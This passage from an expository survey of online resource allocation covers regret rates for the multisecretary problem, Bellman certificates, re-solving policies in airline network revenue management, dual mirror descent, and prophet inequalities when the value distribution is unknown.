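This is smallest when her stock is in balance. But as long as she accepts exactly the upper-block buyers, an imbalance has no tendency to return to zero. An imbalance of 50 seats is one standard deviation with 10,000 buyers left and two with 2,500 left, so x tends to grow.

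She could correct the imbalance by accepting some lower-block buyers or turning away some upper-block ones, but she would lose about 1/2 each time this turned out to be wrong. The risk is worth taking only once the chance of being wrong falls to about 1/√t, which requires x to be of order √(log t). From then on, she corrects just enough to keep x near that level. She then loses about (log t)/t per decision, and the sum over all t is of order (log n)². With a single uniform block, she can instead correct a small imbalance at once by moving her threshold slightly.

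### Bellman certificates

Zhang's proof uses the equation that links the best policy's regret at one stage to its regret at the next, rather than an analysis of what policies do.

Let B(s, c) be the best policy's regret with s buyers and c seats left, and let h(p) = E[(V − p)⁺] be the expected amount by which a buyer's value V exceeds a price p. As before, one more buyer raises the best online value by h(p), where p = J(s−1, c) − J(s−1, c−1) is the seller's price for a seat.

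The prophet gains from an additional buyer only if that buyer's value exceeds S, the c-th largest of the other s − 1 values. Hence H(s, c) = H(s−1, c) + E[h(S)]. The mean of S is H(s−1, c) − H(s−1, c−1), so p equals E[S] − D, where D = B(s−1, c) − B(s−1, c−1) is the difference between two neighbouring regrets. The regret therefore changes by the prophet's gain minus the seller's:

B(s, c) = B(s−1, c) + E[h(S)] − h(E[S] − D).

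For two uniform buyers and one seat, B(1, 1) and D are zero, E[h(S)] is 1/6, and h(1/2) is 1/8. The loss is therefore 1/6 − 1/8, which is the familiar 1/24.

A Bellman certificate is a table of non-negative numbers b(s, c) that satisfies a relaxed version of this equation. Its entries must be zero when there are no seats or enough seats for everyone. For some small number of buyers, they must be no larger than the true regrets. At every later stage, each entry must be at most the right-hand side of the equation with b in place of B.

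By the comparison principle, no entry of a certificate can exceed the true regret. The proof is by induction on the number of buyers. Suppose the entries for s − 1 buyers are no larger than the true regrets. Raising one of these entries never lowers the right-hand side, because worse prospects after accepting or rejecting a buyer can only worsen the seller's present position and do not affect the prophet's. Therefore the entries for s buyers are also no larger than the true regrets.

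We can therefore prove a lower bound on every policy's regret by proposing a table and checking that it satisfies an inequality. The true regrets themselves satisfy this inequality, so in principle the method can prove the exact answer.

The equation also shows what limits the size of a certificate. For values uniform on [0, 1], it becomes

B(s, c) = (1 − c/s)·B(s−1, c) + (c/s)·B(s−1, c−1) + Var(S)/2 − D²/2.

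The first two terms are an average of neighbouring regrets. The variance term adds at most 1/(8(s + 1)) at each stage. The last term is the reduction the seller gets by adjusting her price to steer her stock towards levels with lower regret. When the table's entries change steeply from one stock level to the next, D is large, and this term limits how high the entries can be.

Inside a support gap, the function h is a straight line, because a small change in price does not affect who buys. If E[S] and E[S] − D both lie in the gap, the last term disappears and the equation becomes

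B(s, c) = (1 − q)·B(s−1, c) + q·B(s−1, c−1) + E[Δ(S)],

where q is the share of buyers in the upper block. Δ(S) is zero when S is in the gap. Otherwise it is half the density of the block containing S times the squared distance from S to the gap. In the two-block example, its average is the (1 + x²)/(16t) found above, with s in place of t.

The support gap thus permits a larger certificate for two reasons. The average cutoff stays in the gap, where steep differences between neighbouring entries carry no penalty. In individual runs, however, the cutoff falls in one of the blocks and adds to the regret. When the imbalance is of order √(s log s), this adds an amount of order (log s)/s, which is more than a single uniform block allows.

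Zhang's certificate has height proportional to (log s)² and depends on the imbalance measured in units of √(s log s). Its profile is a bowl with a flat rim, centred on the balanced stock, and beyond the rim it declines very gradually. Near the balanced stock, the average of neighbouring entries in the bowl is high enough for the table to grow with s. On the rim, the Δ term allows this growth. Further out, the proof must combine the Δ term with the effect of the downward slope. Far from balance, the entries are nearly zero.

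A final scaling factor, which may be very small, makes all the inequalities hold. The theorem therefore gives the rate for large n but no usable figure for, say, 10,000 buyers.

### Four rates

The table lists the order of the best policy's regret at the most difficult capacities. The last column shows how much each expression grows when the number of buyers rises from 10,000 to a million.

| Density next to the threshold | Support gap at the threshold | Order of the best regret | Growth |
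|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (β = 0) | No | log n | 1.5 times |
| Positive (β = 0) | Yes | (log n)² | 2.25 times |
| Falls to zero (β > 0) | No | n^(β/(2(β+1))) | 3.2 times for β = 1 |
| Falls to zero (β > 0) | Yes | n^(β/(2(β+1))) × (log n)^((β+2)/(2(β+1))) | 4.3 times for β = 1 |

Zhang also proved the lower bound in the last row, again by a certificate. The bound applies when the number of seats exceeds the expected number of upper-block buyers by a fixed multiple of √(n log n). The rough calculation suggests a reason for this shift. With β = 0, every stage contributes to the loss, so a stock that starts balanced has time to drift out of balance. With β > 0, most of the loss comes early, when many buyers remain, so the stock has to start out of balance.

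Besbes and colleagues concluded from their upper bounds that support gaps are not a fundamental driver of achievable regret. Zhang's results qualify this by showing that a gap unavoidably raises the seller's regret by a power of log n. For large n, though, how thinly values are spread near the threshold matters more, because it determines the power of n in the regret.

### A fixed number of seats

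In all these results, the number of seats k grows in proportion to the number of buyers n. In *Optimal Dynamic Policies for the Multisecretary Problem with Many Candidates*, Abdallah and Sahin (2026) instead keep k fixed as n grows. They consider this more realistic for elite hiring or venture capital, where the aim is to find rare outliers.

Rules based on the ratio of seats to buyers do less well here. With one seat and 100 buyers with uniform values, the re-solving policy loses 0.016, while the best policy loses about 0.009. With a million buyers, both losses are tiny, but the re-solving policy loses about six times as much as the best policy. When s buyers remain, the re-solving policy accepts the next one with probability 1/s, which is too selective for uniform values.

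The best probability depends on the upper tail of the distribution, as three cases with one seat show.

| Distribution | Best chance of accepting the next buyer, for large s | Regret of the best policy, for large n |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 2/s | 1/n |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 1/s | 0.58 |
| Heavy-tailed, with P(V > v) = 1/v² for v ≥ 1 | 1/(2s) | 0.36√n |

The seller should wait longer than the ratio suggests when values have a heavy tail, because a much larger value may still come, whereas with uniform values no later value can be much better than a good current one.

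Abdallah and Sahin characterise the best policy for any fixed k. It replaces the number of remaining candidates with an "effective number" that depends on the distribution's tail. This number is larger than the true number for short-tailed distributions such as the uniform, equal to it for light-tailed ones such as the exponential, and smaller for heavy-tailed ones. The factors 2, 1 and 1/2 in the one-seat table follow the same order.

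They also derive threshold policies whose regret relative to the best online value, not the hindsight optimum, tends to zero after suitable scaling as n grows. In the heavy-tailed example, the best online policy earns about 80% of the hindsight optimum, however many buyers there are.

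## Several resources at once

A passenger flying from A to C through B needs a seat on two flights. If the airline sells the seat from A to B to someone going only to B, the seat from B to C may go unsold. This kind of problem is called network revenue management. Bumpensanti and Wang (2018), in *A Re-solving Heuristic with Uniformly Bounded Loss for Network Revenue Management*, point out that an airline can't solve it one flight at a time, because some itineraries use several flights. Dynamic programming doesn't help much either, because with ten flights of 300 seats each, the table of best online values needs about 6 × 10²⁴ entries for every stage.

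### The linear program and its prices

In a given run, let Z_j be the number of requests of type j, r_j their fare and a_ij the number of seats each needs on flight i, which has C_i seats. A prophet who knows these numbers accepts z_j requests of each type, chosen to

maximise Σ_j r_j z_j, subject to Σ_j a_ij z_j ≤ C_i for every flight i and 0 ≤ z_j ≤ Z_j for every type j.

This is the hindsight linear program. Its average value is the hindsight optimum, or slightly more if the prophet may accept fractions of requests. Replacing each Z_j by its mean gives the fluid plan.

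In an invented example, two flights, A to B and B to C, have 5,000 seats each. Each of 10,000 requests is equally likely to come from a local passenger on the first flight paying 3, a local passenger on the second paying 3, or a through passenger from A to C paying 5. Two locals, one on each flight, pay 6 for the seats that a through passenger would take for 5, but a through passenger pays more than one local with the other seat left empty. The prophet therefore sells to as many pairs of locals as he can and fills the other seats with through passengers. If N₁ locals request the first flight and N₂ request the second, he earns 25,000 + min(N₁, N₂).

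The shadow price of a flight is how much his total would rise if that flight had one more seat. Suppose more locals want the first flight than the second. An extra seat on the first flight would go to a local he had turned away, so its price is 3. An extra seat on the second would let him replace a local on the first flight with a through passenger, so its price is 5 − 3 = 2. If more locals want the second flight, the two prices swap.

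Airlines use such prices to decide which requests to accept, selling an itinerary if its fare covers the sum of the prices of its seats. Talluri and van Ryzin (1998), in *An Analysis of Bid-Price Controls for Network Revenue Management*, show that this rule can fail even with the best possible prices. Their airline has one seat left on each of two flights and two periods to go. In the first period, either a through passenger offers $500 for both seats, with probability 0.4, or a local passenger offers $250 for one, with probability 0.3 for each flight. In the second period, only a through passenger can come, again offering $500, with probability 0.8. The airline should accept a through passenger in the first period but refuse either local, since keeping both seats for the second period is worth an expected $400. But if each seat's price is high enough to refuse a local, the two prices add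 up to more than $500, and the rule also refuses the through passenger. The best prices earn an expected $400, while the best policy earns $440.

The prices fail because one seat is worthless without the other, so losing either seat loses as much value as losing both. This matters less at large scale. Talluri and van Ryzin prove that if capacity and demand both grow in proportion to n, an airline that sets its prices once and never changes them loses at most a share of order 1/√n of its revenue. This bound still allows a total loss of order √n.

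### What re-solving achieved

The first improvement came from recomputing the plan once. According to Bumpensanti and Wang, Reiman and Wang showed in 2008 that doing this at a random time that depends on sales so far makes the loss grow more slowly than √n. If about √n requests are left at that point, the loss is of order n^(1/4). For a million requests, ignoring constant factors, that is a loss of about 32, compared with 1,000 without recomputing.

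In 2012, Jasin and Kumar proposed a policy that re-solves the fluid plan after each unit of time and accepts each type of request with the probability in the new plan. Its loss stays bounded as n grows, provided that the original plan is nondegenerate. When the optimal plan is unique, this means that it meets exactly as many limits as there are request types. The limits are the seats on each flight and, for each type, accepting no requests or accepting all of them.

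In the example, the fluid plan accepts all the locals and half the through passengers. This fills both flights and accepts everyone of two types, so the plan meets four limits with only three types of request, which makes it degenerate. If the second flight had 5,500 seats, the plan would turn away some locals on the first flight and meet only three limits. Small changes in the number of seats would then change how many locals it turned away, but not which type of passenger it turned away.

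### Two flights in balance

With 5,000 seats on each flight, a small imbalance in the remaining seats determines which locals the re-solving seller turns away. Suppose she has 2,960 seats left on the first flight and 3,000 on the second, and expects 6,000 more requests, including requests from 2,000 locals for each flight. The new plan fills the second flight with its 2,000 locals and 1,000 through passengers, which leaves only 1,960 seats for locals on the first. So she turns away 2% of the locals who ask for the first flight. If the second flight later becomes the fuller one by chance, she turns away locals on that flight instead.

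Turning away one local on each flight is a mistake, because a through passenger then takes both seats for 5 when the two locals would have paid 6. The prophet avoids this by turning away locals only on the flight that more of them request. By a rough calculation, with 10,000 requests the seller turns away about 51 locals on each flight, while the prophet turns away about 65 on one flight and none on the other. The seller's 37 extra refusals make up about 19 pairs, and each pair loses 1, so she earns about 19 less than the prophet. With a million requests she would earn about 190 less, because the imbalance between the two flights' local requests grows like √n and keeps changing sign.

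The prices switch when the plan does. If one flight is even slightly short, its price is 3 and the other's is 2. If the flights are exactly in balance, any two prices between 2 and 3 that add up to 5 are optimal.

Re-solving can even do worse than keeping the original plan. Bumpensanti and Wang simulated a single flight with a low fare of 1 and as many seats as expected high-fare passengers. Re-solving lost less than a fixed plan when the high fare was 2, but more when it was 5. The fixed plan accepts every high fare and no low ones, so it loses only the low fare of 1 on each empty seat. The re-solving seller sometimes turns away a high fare and later accepts a low one, losing the difference between them. By the same rough calculation as before, with 5,000 expected high-fare passengers, she loses about 16 when the high fare is 2 and 64 when it is 5, while the fixed plan loses about 28 in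 both cases.

Re-solving can also do badly when the capacity is only close to degenerate, as it did in the same simulations with 5% fewer seats. Jasin and Kumar's bound still applies there, but its constant becomes arbitrarily large as the capacity approaches a degenerate one.

### Keeping the plan steady

Bumpensanti and Wang proved a bounded loss without the nondegeneracy condition. Their policy re-solves only about log log n times, on the schedule described earlier, and rounds acceptance probabilities that are close to 0 or 1. When it re-solves with τ periods remaining, it treats a probability below τ^(−1/4) as 0 and one above 1 − τ^(−1/4) as 1.

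In the two-flight example, the seller first re-solves when about 2,150 requests are left. By then one flight typically has about 72 more seats than the other, and the plan would turn away about 10% of the locals on the fuller flight. The rounding threshold is 15%, so she still accepts all of them. She can wait because enough locals are still to come to correct the imbalance later.

The proof considers the re-solves one at a time. Following a fixed plan from any re-solve to the end loses only about the square root of the number of requests that remain. Starting from a million requests, this loss is of order √100,000 ≈ 316 after the first re-solve, 121 after the second and 54 after the third. Each early stretch adds only a tiny loss, because its random deviations are almost always small enough to correct. If there is only one re-solve, Reiman and Wang's later one gives a better result, but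 Bumpensanti and Wang note that adding more after it doesn't improve the order of the loss.

Vera and Banerjee's rule accepts a request if the updated plan would accept at least half of the requests of its type. Its loss also stays bounded with several resources, which they again prove by compensated coupling. With 1,000 requests to go in the example, the seller turns away locals on the fuller flight only if it has at least 167 fewer seats left than the other. The difference between the numbers of locals still to come has a standard deviation of 26, so she is then almost certainly right to turn them away. Bumpensanti and Wang assume Poisson arrivals at constant, known rates, whereas Vera and Banerjee's result also covers known rates that vary over time and some arrivals that depend on earlier ones.

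Neither result guarantees a small loss. Li and Zhang cite a construction by Zhang in which, for a suitable n, every policy's regret is exponential in the number of resources. So even a bound that doesn't grow with n can be of little use to an airline with hundreds of flights, unless its network is much easier than the worst case.

The bounded-regret results also assume that all the stock is available at the start. *Online Linear Programming with Replenishment* (2026) studies two resources that each receive one new unit per period. With six types of order and a degenerate fluid plan, every policy has regret that grows at least as fast as √n, even if it knows the distribution.

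### Continuous values and random sizes

With continuous values, Bray's logarithmic rate carries over to several resources under regularity conditions on the distribution and the fluid plan. Lyu uses conditions of this type, and they come to three requirements:

- Requests differ enough in what they use that the price of each resource has an effect of its own.
- A small change in prices changes the chance of accepting a request in proportion.
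- Each resource is either scarce, with a positive price, or has capacity to spare on average. None is exactly on the border between the two.

The last requirement rules out one common form of degeneracy. Jiang, Ma and Zhang dropped the nondegeneracy conditions in 2025 and still obtained regret of order (log n)². They assume that values are continuous with a bounded density and that requests can use only finitely many combinations of resources. Zhang's lower bound for one resource with a support gap means that this order can't be improved in general.

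In July 2026, Zhang's *Online Resource Allocation with Continuous Random Consumption* extended the analysis to requests whose size is also random and continuous, like parcels of varying weight. The seller knows the distribution. Each request belongs to one of finitely many types. Its type fixes the proportions in which it uses the resources, and its size determines how much it uses. The analysis then depends on the ratio of value to size and on how many requests have a ratio close to the cutoff between acceptance and rejection.

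Two examples with one resource show the effect. In both, sizes are uniform between 1 and 2, so n requests need 1.5n units on average. In the first, the value is independent of the size and also uniform between 1 and 2. In the second, the ratio of value to size is independent of the size and uniform between 1/2 and 2. If the capacity is 1.4n, regret in both examples is at most of order (log n)². If the capacity is exactly 1.5n, the fluid plan accepts every request and is degenerate. The (log n)² bound still holds in the second example, but regret in the first is of order n^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

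The first example is harder because very few requests have a ratio near the minimum of 1/2, which requires both a value near 1 and a size near 2. Only about 0.04% of requests have a ratio within 0.01 of the minimum, compared with 0.67% in the second example. With 10,000 requests, total demand varies by about 29 units. If demand exceeds capacity by that much, the prophet turns away the 29 units with the lowest ratios. Those ratios reach 0.019 above the minimum in the first example, but only 0.003 in the second. The seller can't tell early on whether she will run short of capacity, and if she accepts a request with the lowest ratio, she may later have to turn away a somewhat better one. The wider the range of these ratios, the more value she loses with each such mistake.

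Zhang describes this with an exponent 𝔭, for which the resources requested at ratios within ε of the cutoff are at least of order ε^𝔭 times the total. A variation of √n units then corresponds to a range of ratios of width n^(−1/(2𝔭)), and the product of the two gives regret of order

n^(1/2 − 1/(2𝔭)).

The first example has 𝔭 = 2 and the second has 𝔭 = 1. Zhang proves that a single policy achieves this order, up to logarithmic factors, for every 𝔭 above 1, and achieves (log n)² for 𝔭 = 1. For every 𝔭 above 1, there are instances on which no policy achieves a smaller power of n. The policy's guarantee holds at all capacities, including degenerate ones, but it requires bounded values, sizes bounded away from zero, ratios that fill a single interval for each type, and further conditions on how sizes and ratios vary together near the ends of that interval.

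The policy extends the simulation method of Besbes and colleagues, which avoids the flipping prices by averaging over many possible futures. The seller accepts a request if its value exceeds what a prophet would lose, on average, by giving up the capacity the request needs. In the example with two balanced flights, the prophet loses 3 by giving up a seat on the first flight in about half the futures and 2 in the others. The average is about 2.5, so the seller would accept locals on both flights. As one flight fills, its price rises gradually towards 3 instead of jumping there.

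### How much computation is needed

Solving a large linear program for every request can take too long, for instance when an online retailer has to assign each order to a warehouse immediately. Li and Zhang describe several ways to reduce the computation. A method by He and coauthors solves the fluid problem once, at the start, and then adjusts the prices after each request. Its regret is bounded if the fluid plan is nondegenerate. A method by Li, Wang and Zhang doesn't need to know the distribution or assume nondegeneracy, and it solves about log log n linear programs using the requests seen so far.

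Two methods from autumn 2026 solve none. Lyu's method allows continuous distributions and keeps one price per resource. After each request, it lowers a resource's price if the request used less of it than the average stock left for each remaining request, and raises the price if it used more. The adjustments shrink in the first half of the sequence, as the seller learns the right price, and grow again in the second half.

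The steps need to grow because each decision matters more towards the end. Suppose 50 units are left for 100 requests with uniform values, and the seller rejects the next one. She can now accept 50 of the remaining 99, or 50.5%. A step sized for the middle of a long sequence might raise her acceptance rate only from 50% to 50.1%, so she would fall further behind. Lyu's larger step raises it to 51%, and she starts to catch up. Under the three regularity requirements, the regret is of order log n. The seller doesn't need to know the distribution, but she needs a lower bound on how strongly requests respond to prices.

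Li and Zhang's method of small steps applies when there are finitely many types of request. It stores a plan instead of prices, and updates the plan for one type at a time. Each step moves towards the more valuable actions and away from any that would use more capacity than remains. The seller then takes the action with the largest share in the plan for the current request. The regret stays bounded even if she has to estimate the probabilities as she goes.

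The table summarises the methods. "Degeneracy allowed" does not mean that a method has no other conditions.

| Method | Values | Degeneracy allowed | Must know the distribution | Order of regret | Linear programs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reiman and Wang | Finite | Yes | Yes | Below √n | 2 |
| Jasin and Kumar | Finite | No | Yes | Bounded | About log n |
| Bumpensanti and Wang | Finite | Yes | Yes | Bounded | About log log n |
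| Vera and Banerjee | Finite | Yes | Yes | Bounded | n |
| He and coauthors | Finite | No | Yes | Bounded | 1 |
| Li, Wang and Zhang | Finite | Yes | No | Bounded | About log log n |
| Li and Zhang | Finite | Yes | No | Bounded | 0 |
| Bray | Continuous | No | No | log n | About n |
| Jiang, Ma and Zhang | Continuous | Yes | Yes | (log n)² | About n |
| Lyu | Continuous | No | No | log n | 0 |

When there is time to solve linear programs, avoiding them loses some value. Li and Zhang simulated a retailer with five warehouses and known order probabilities. With 100,000 orders, their method lost 0.19% of the hindsight optimum on average, or 0.07% if it started from the solution of one linear program. Vera and Banerjee's policy, which solves one for every order, lost 0.035%.

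The loss does not yet appear bounded in these simulations. With 1,000 orders, the method lost 1.4%. If the total value grows in proportion to the number of orders, the loss in money rose about 14-fold as the number of orders rose 100-fold, from 1,000 to 100,000, which is faster than √n. By the theorem, this growth must eventually stop, but in these instances it does so only beyond 100,000 orders.

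### Why dual methods stop at √n

Dual mirror descent is an older method that also solves no linear programs and doesn't require knowledge of the distribution. In its simplest form, it starts every price at zero. After each request, it changes each resource's price by 1/√n times the difference between the amount of that resource the request used and its original capacity per request. Its regret is of order √n for every distribution with bounded values.

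When n buyers arrive for n/2 seats and are equally likely to value a seat at 3, 2 or 1, the loss comes from starting the price at 0, when it should settle at 2. Each acceptance raises the price by 1/(2√n), and each rejection lowers it by the same amount. To bring the price up to 2, the rule must accept 2√n more buyers than it would if it used the seats at an even rate. With 10,000 buyers, that is 200 extra seats, so the seats run out about 400 buyers before the end. The seller loses about 200 in total, because she sells seats early to buyers who value them at 1 and has none left for the final buyers who value them at 3. If she had started with a price of 2, the same rule would have lost only an amount that stays bounded as n grows.

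With larger steps, the price would reach the right level sooner but fluctuate more. With steps of size η, the loss from finding the right price is of order 1/η. If values are continuous, the loss from fluctuations is of order η per buyer, or nη in total. A step of 1/√n balances the two losses.

The papers on dual mirror descent use Kleinberg's three-value example, in which the distribution changes with n, to show that no method can improve on a loss of order √n uniformly over distributions. The argument also holds with several resources, because all but one of them can be abundant.

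The same limit applies to the bounded-regret policies, but only for the worst distribution at each n. On other distributions, these policies can lose much less than dual mirror descent.

This can happen even when most types of request are very rare. Li and Zhang simulated a retailer with 85 million types of order, too many to solve the fluid problem. With 100,000 orders, when nearly every order was of a new type, their method and dual mirror descent both lost about 4.9%. With 100 million orders, their method lost 0.26% and dual mirror descent lost 1.95%.

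## When the distribution itself is uncertain

A shop that opens in a new town doesn't know who will walk in tomorrow or what people there usually pay. Most of the sellers discussed so far knew the distribution of values but not the draws. Not knowing the distribution can cost a seller most of what she would otherwise earn, or almost nothing, depending mainly on whether she can learn about it before the decisions that matter.

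### From a prior to a bound on every policy

Yao's minimax principle turns a random choice of instance into a bound on every policy. Let A(I) be what policy A earns on average on instance I, and H(I) the prophet's expected value there. Suppose we draw I from some prior and show that no deterministic policy earns more than c times the prophet's value, when both are averaged over the prior. Randomized policies can't do better, since each is a mixture of deterministic ones. For every policy, the average of

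A(I) − c·H(I)

is then at most zero, so on at least one instance the policy earns no more than c·H(I). Hence no seller who must cope with every instance can guarantee more than c. For regret, the smallest average loss over the prior is likewise a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The coin toss between a second buyer worth 0 and one worth 2, in the opening section, was an example.

Because c compares two averages, instances where the prophet's value is large count for more. This is why the hard priors below assign tiny probabilities to enormous values.

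We can also read the principle as a game in which one player picks the prior and the other picks the policy. If the order of their moves makes no difference, some prior gives a bound equal to the best possible guarantee. This holds when a seller chooses one of several values between 0 and 1 that arrive in a fixed order. According to Mahdian and colleagues, Hill and Kertz proved in 1983 that a seller who knows the joint distribution of correlated values may still have to lose 1/e, or about 0.368. A seller who knows only the range can limit her loss to the same amount, so knowing the joint distribution doesn't improve the worst case. She draws U uniformly from [0, 1] and posts the price e^(−U). If the highest value z is above 1/e, her average revenue is z − 1/e, and if it is lower, she can't lose more than 1/e.

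### One seat and an unknown common distribution

Suppose a seller has one seat, and n values come independently from one distribution. If she knows the distribution, she can guarantee about 0.745 of the hindsight optimum. If she doesn't, the best guarantee for large n is 1/e, as *Prophet Inequalities for Independent Random Variables from an Unknown Distribution* (Correa, Dütting and colleagues, 2018) proves.

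The secretary rule achieves the factor 1/e. The seller turns away the first r buyers and then accepts the first one who beats all of them. If the highest value is in position j > r, she gets it when the best of the earlier j − 1 values is among the first r, which has probability r/(j − 1). Averaging over j gives about (r/n)·ln(n/r), which is largest at r = n/e, where it equals 1/e. Given the set of values, every order is equally likely, so she collects the maximum with probability at least 1/e, whatever its size.

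The guarantee can't be improved, even though this argument ignores everything she earns when she misses the maximum. The proof fixes the seller's policy first and then constructs a distribution on which it does poorly. With two buyers, her policy amounts to a function p(x), the probability of accepting a first value of x. This function must be almost constant on some infinite set of whole numbers. If all values come from that set, she accepts the first buyer with nearly the same probability whatever he offers. For more buyers, Ramsey's theorem, a result about unavoidable patterns in large sets, gives a set on which she responds only to whether a value is the highest so far.

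From that set, Correa and colleagues take n³ ordinary values and one value u that is at least n³ times larger than any of them. Each buyer has value u with probability 1/n². For n = 10, u appears in 9.6% of runs and accounts for about 99% of the prophet's expected value. The seller must therefore accept u when it appears, but she treats it like any other record, so she does little better than in the secretary problem.

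A seller who knew this distribution would wait for a draw of u and earn about 99% of the prophet's value. So almost none of the loss on this instance comes from not knowing the draws in advance.

Past observations don't raise the ceiling above 1/e if their number grows more slowly than n. With n − 1 observations, the following rule guarantees 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. The seller uses the highest observation as the threshold for the first buyer. If she rejects him, she adds his value to the observations, discards one of the resulting n values at random, and uses the highest remaining value as the threshold for the next buyer. Correa and colleagues show that the n − 1 values she holds always behave like fresh draws. She therefore accepts each buyer she reaches with probability 1/n, and an accepted value is worth H on average because it is the highest of n draws. The chance that she accepts anybody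 is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, which is at least 1 − 1/e.

Correa, Dütting and colleagues (2020), in *Unknown I.I.D. Prophets*, improved the guarantees for n or fewer observations. With βn observations, the best possible guarantee is (1 + β)/e for β up to 0.58.

| Past observations from the common distribution | Share of H guaranteed | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| n/4 | 0.460 | 0.460 |
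| n/2 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| n | 0.649 | 0.693 |
| A large enough multiple of n | As close to 0.745 as desired | 0.745 |

The last row is from *Optimal Single-Choice Prophet Inequalities from Samples*. Its method uses on the order of n/ε⁶ observations to come within ε of 0.745. Even for ε = 0.1, that is a million times n, up to a constant factor.

### A known list of possible worlds

A seller may know how buyers behave on good days and on bad days, and how common each kind is, without knowing which kind today is. In a 2020 paper, Correa and colleagues show that this knowledge need not help. Even if the seller knows a finite list of candidate distributions and the probability of each, 1/e remains the ceiling. The proof uses the game between prior and policy. The earlier construction allowed infinitely many possible values, in which case the order of the players' moves can't simply be swapped,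 so they rebuilt it with finitely many.

That result allowed the list of possible worlds to be as long as necessary. In November 2026, AmaniHamedani and colleagues showed that with K worlds, if the values are independent and identically distributed once the world is fixed, no policy can guarantee more than 1/e plus a constant times 1/√K.

In their instance, the possible values in world h are 1, n³, n⁶ and so on up to n^(3h). Each buyer has the world's top value with probability 1/n². Each world is n³ times less likely than the one before, but its top value is n³ times larger, so all K worlds contribute about equally to the prophet's average.

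Suppose the highest value among the first t buyers is v. The odds are about n³ to 1 that v is the top value in the seller's world, but if it isn't, she stands to gain n³ times as much by waiting. Summed over all the higher worlds, the average value of each later buyer is about v/t, for every v, as long as many higher worlds remain. She learns which worlds are impossible, but this changes only the scale of her problem, so only the time t matters, as in the secretary problem.

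The proof bounds all policies at once using a hypothetical payment equal to the sum of all values from a random buyer T onwards. T lies between n/e and n, with density 1/s at position s, so the payment covers n/e buyers on average. The prophet earns nearly the sum of all n values, because two large values rarely appear in one run. The payment therefore averages about 1/e of the prophet's value.

It remains to show that no seller can beat the payment, which follows if its expected amount, given what she has seen, is never less than the value on offer. Let c(t) = 1 − ln(n/t) be the probability that T has come by time t, for t between n/e and n. If a record v arrives at time t, the payment includes it with probability c(t). Later buyers are worth v/t each and count with probability c(s), so they add about

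(v/t) · ∫ₜⁿ c(s) ds = (v/t) · t(1 − c(t)) = v(1 − c(t)).

The two parts sum to v. The payment is worth more for earlier t. Corrections for finite n and K are of order 1/n and n/K. Setting n to about √K makes both of order 1/√K.

AmaniHamedani and colleagues improve on 1/e by letting the seller bet on the world that contributes most to the prophet's average, which must account for at least 1/K of it. They adapt an earlier policy that earns at least 1/e + 1/K of the prophet's value if the bet is right and only slightly less than 1/e if it is wrong. For K of at least 39, the net gain over 1/e is 0.26/K², or about 0.00003 for a hundred worlds. With two worlds, the same method guarantees about 0.38. Since the constant in the ceiling is unspecified, the best guarantee for the merchant with good and bad days is still unknown and might be well above 0.38.

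### When the lesson comes too late

If the distribution within each world may differ from buyer to buyer, the limit is worse, and no policy can guarantee more than 1/K. The hard instance with three worlds and a ratio parameter of 0.01 is as follows.

| World | Probability | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9900 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0099 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.000099 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

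The prophet takes the last positive value. Each world contributes 0.99 to his average, for a total of 2.97. The seller has three sensible plans, which earn her on average 1 if she accepts the first buyer, 0.9999 if she waits for a second value of 100, and 0.99 if she holds out for 10,000. The best policy therefore gets 1/2.97, or about 0.337, of the prophet's value. This share approaches one third as the ratio parameter shrinks towards zero.

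In any one of these worlds the values are certain, so a seller who knew the world would match the prophet. She can learn the world from the values, but each value shows only whether her previous decision was right. If the second value is 0, she knows she is in world 1, but she has already turned away the buyer worth 1. If it is 100, she can rule out world 1, and the odds of world 2 against world 3 are 100 to 1. Accepting gives her 100 and waiting gives her 99 on average, so she faces the same dilemma as before with larger values.

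The gambler can guarantee half of the 1/K ceiling. She picks the world that contributes most to the prophet's average and uses the single-price rule for that world, which earns her at least 1/(2K) of that average.

Uncertainty about the distribution makes the buyers' values correlated, since early values give information about later ones. With n buyers and arbitrary correlation, the seller can guarantee at most 1/n of the prophet's expected value, even if she knows the joint distribution. AmaniHamedani and colleagues use a chain that starts at 1. Each value is B times the last with probability 1/B, and otherwise the chain drops to 0 and stays there. The seller's expected value is at most 1 whatever she does, while with three buyers and B = 100 the prophet's is 2.98. She could guarantee 1/n without knowing the distribution by choosing a position at random and accepting whoever arrives there.

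### Approaching the best Bayesian policy

These ceilings limit how well the seller can do relative to the prophet, but she can still benefit from learning as values arrive. Suppose there are three buyers and two possible worlds. In the common world, which has probability 0.9999, each value is 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0. In the rare world, each value is a million with probability 0.01 and otherwise 100. A seller whose decisions ignore earlier values earns about 4 on average. The best policy rejects a first value of 100 but accepts 100 after seeing a 0, which occurs only in the common world. It earns about 5, while the prophet earns about 6. AmaniHamedani and colleagues construct other instances in which the gain from learning is arbitrarily large.

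The difficulty is computational, because the dynamic program must consider exponentially many histories. AmaniHamedani and colleagues get around it by improving a crude policy in steps. Suppose a policy earns a share α of the prophet's value. At each moment the seller can also compute a forecast, the prophet's expected value given what she has seen. She now mixes two rules:

- With probability 1/(1 + ln(1/α)), she follows the original policy.
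- Otherwise, she draws a random fraction between α and 1 and accepts the first value that is at least that fraction of the current forecast.

The second rule does well in runs where some value comes close to the forecast, and the first does well in the other runs. Together they earn at least 1/(1 + ln(1/α)) of the best online value. The proof then reduces the forecast in runs where no value comes close to it. The smaller forecast never falls below the value on offer, so it remains an upper bound on what any online policy can earn, and the seller can repeat the step.

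The guaranteed share of the best online value rises from the secretary rule's 1/e to 0.5, 0.59, 0.66 and 0.70 in the first four steps. With more steps it gets arbitrarily close to 1. With identical distributions in each world, the computing time is polynomial for any fixed accuracy. In the other two cases it grows slightly faster than polynomially. For arbitrarily correlated values, the seller must also be able to look up the conditional probabilities and forecasts. If she could only simulate possible futures, no polynomial-time policy could guarantee more than 6/7 of the best online value, even with a single world.

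In the three-world example, the best online value is 1, so even a seller with perfect computation gets only a third of the prophet's value.

### Unknown values in random order

A seller may assume no distribution and rely only on the buyers arriving in random order. Mahdian and colleagues measure her loss in absolute terms when she chooses one of several values between 0 and 1. The secretary rule does badly by this measure. If one value is 1 and the others are nearly 0, it misses the 1 with probability 1 − 1/e, for an expected loss of about 0.632.

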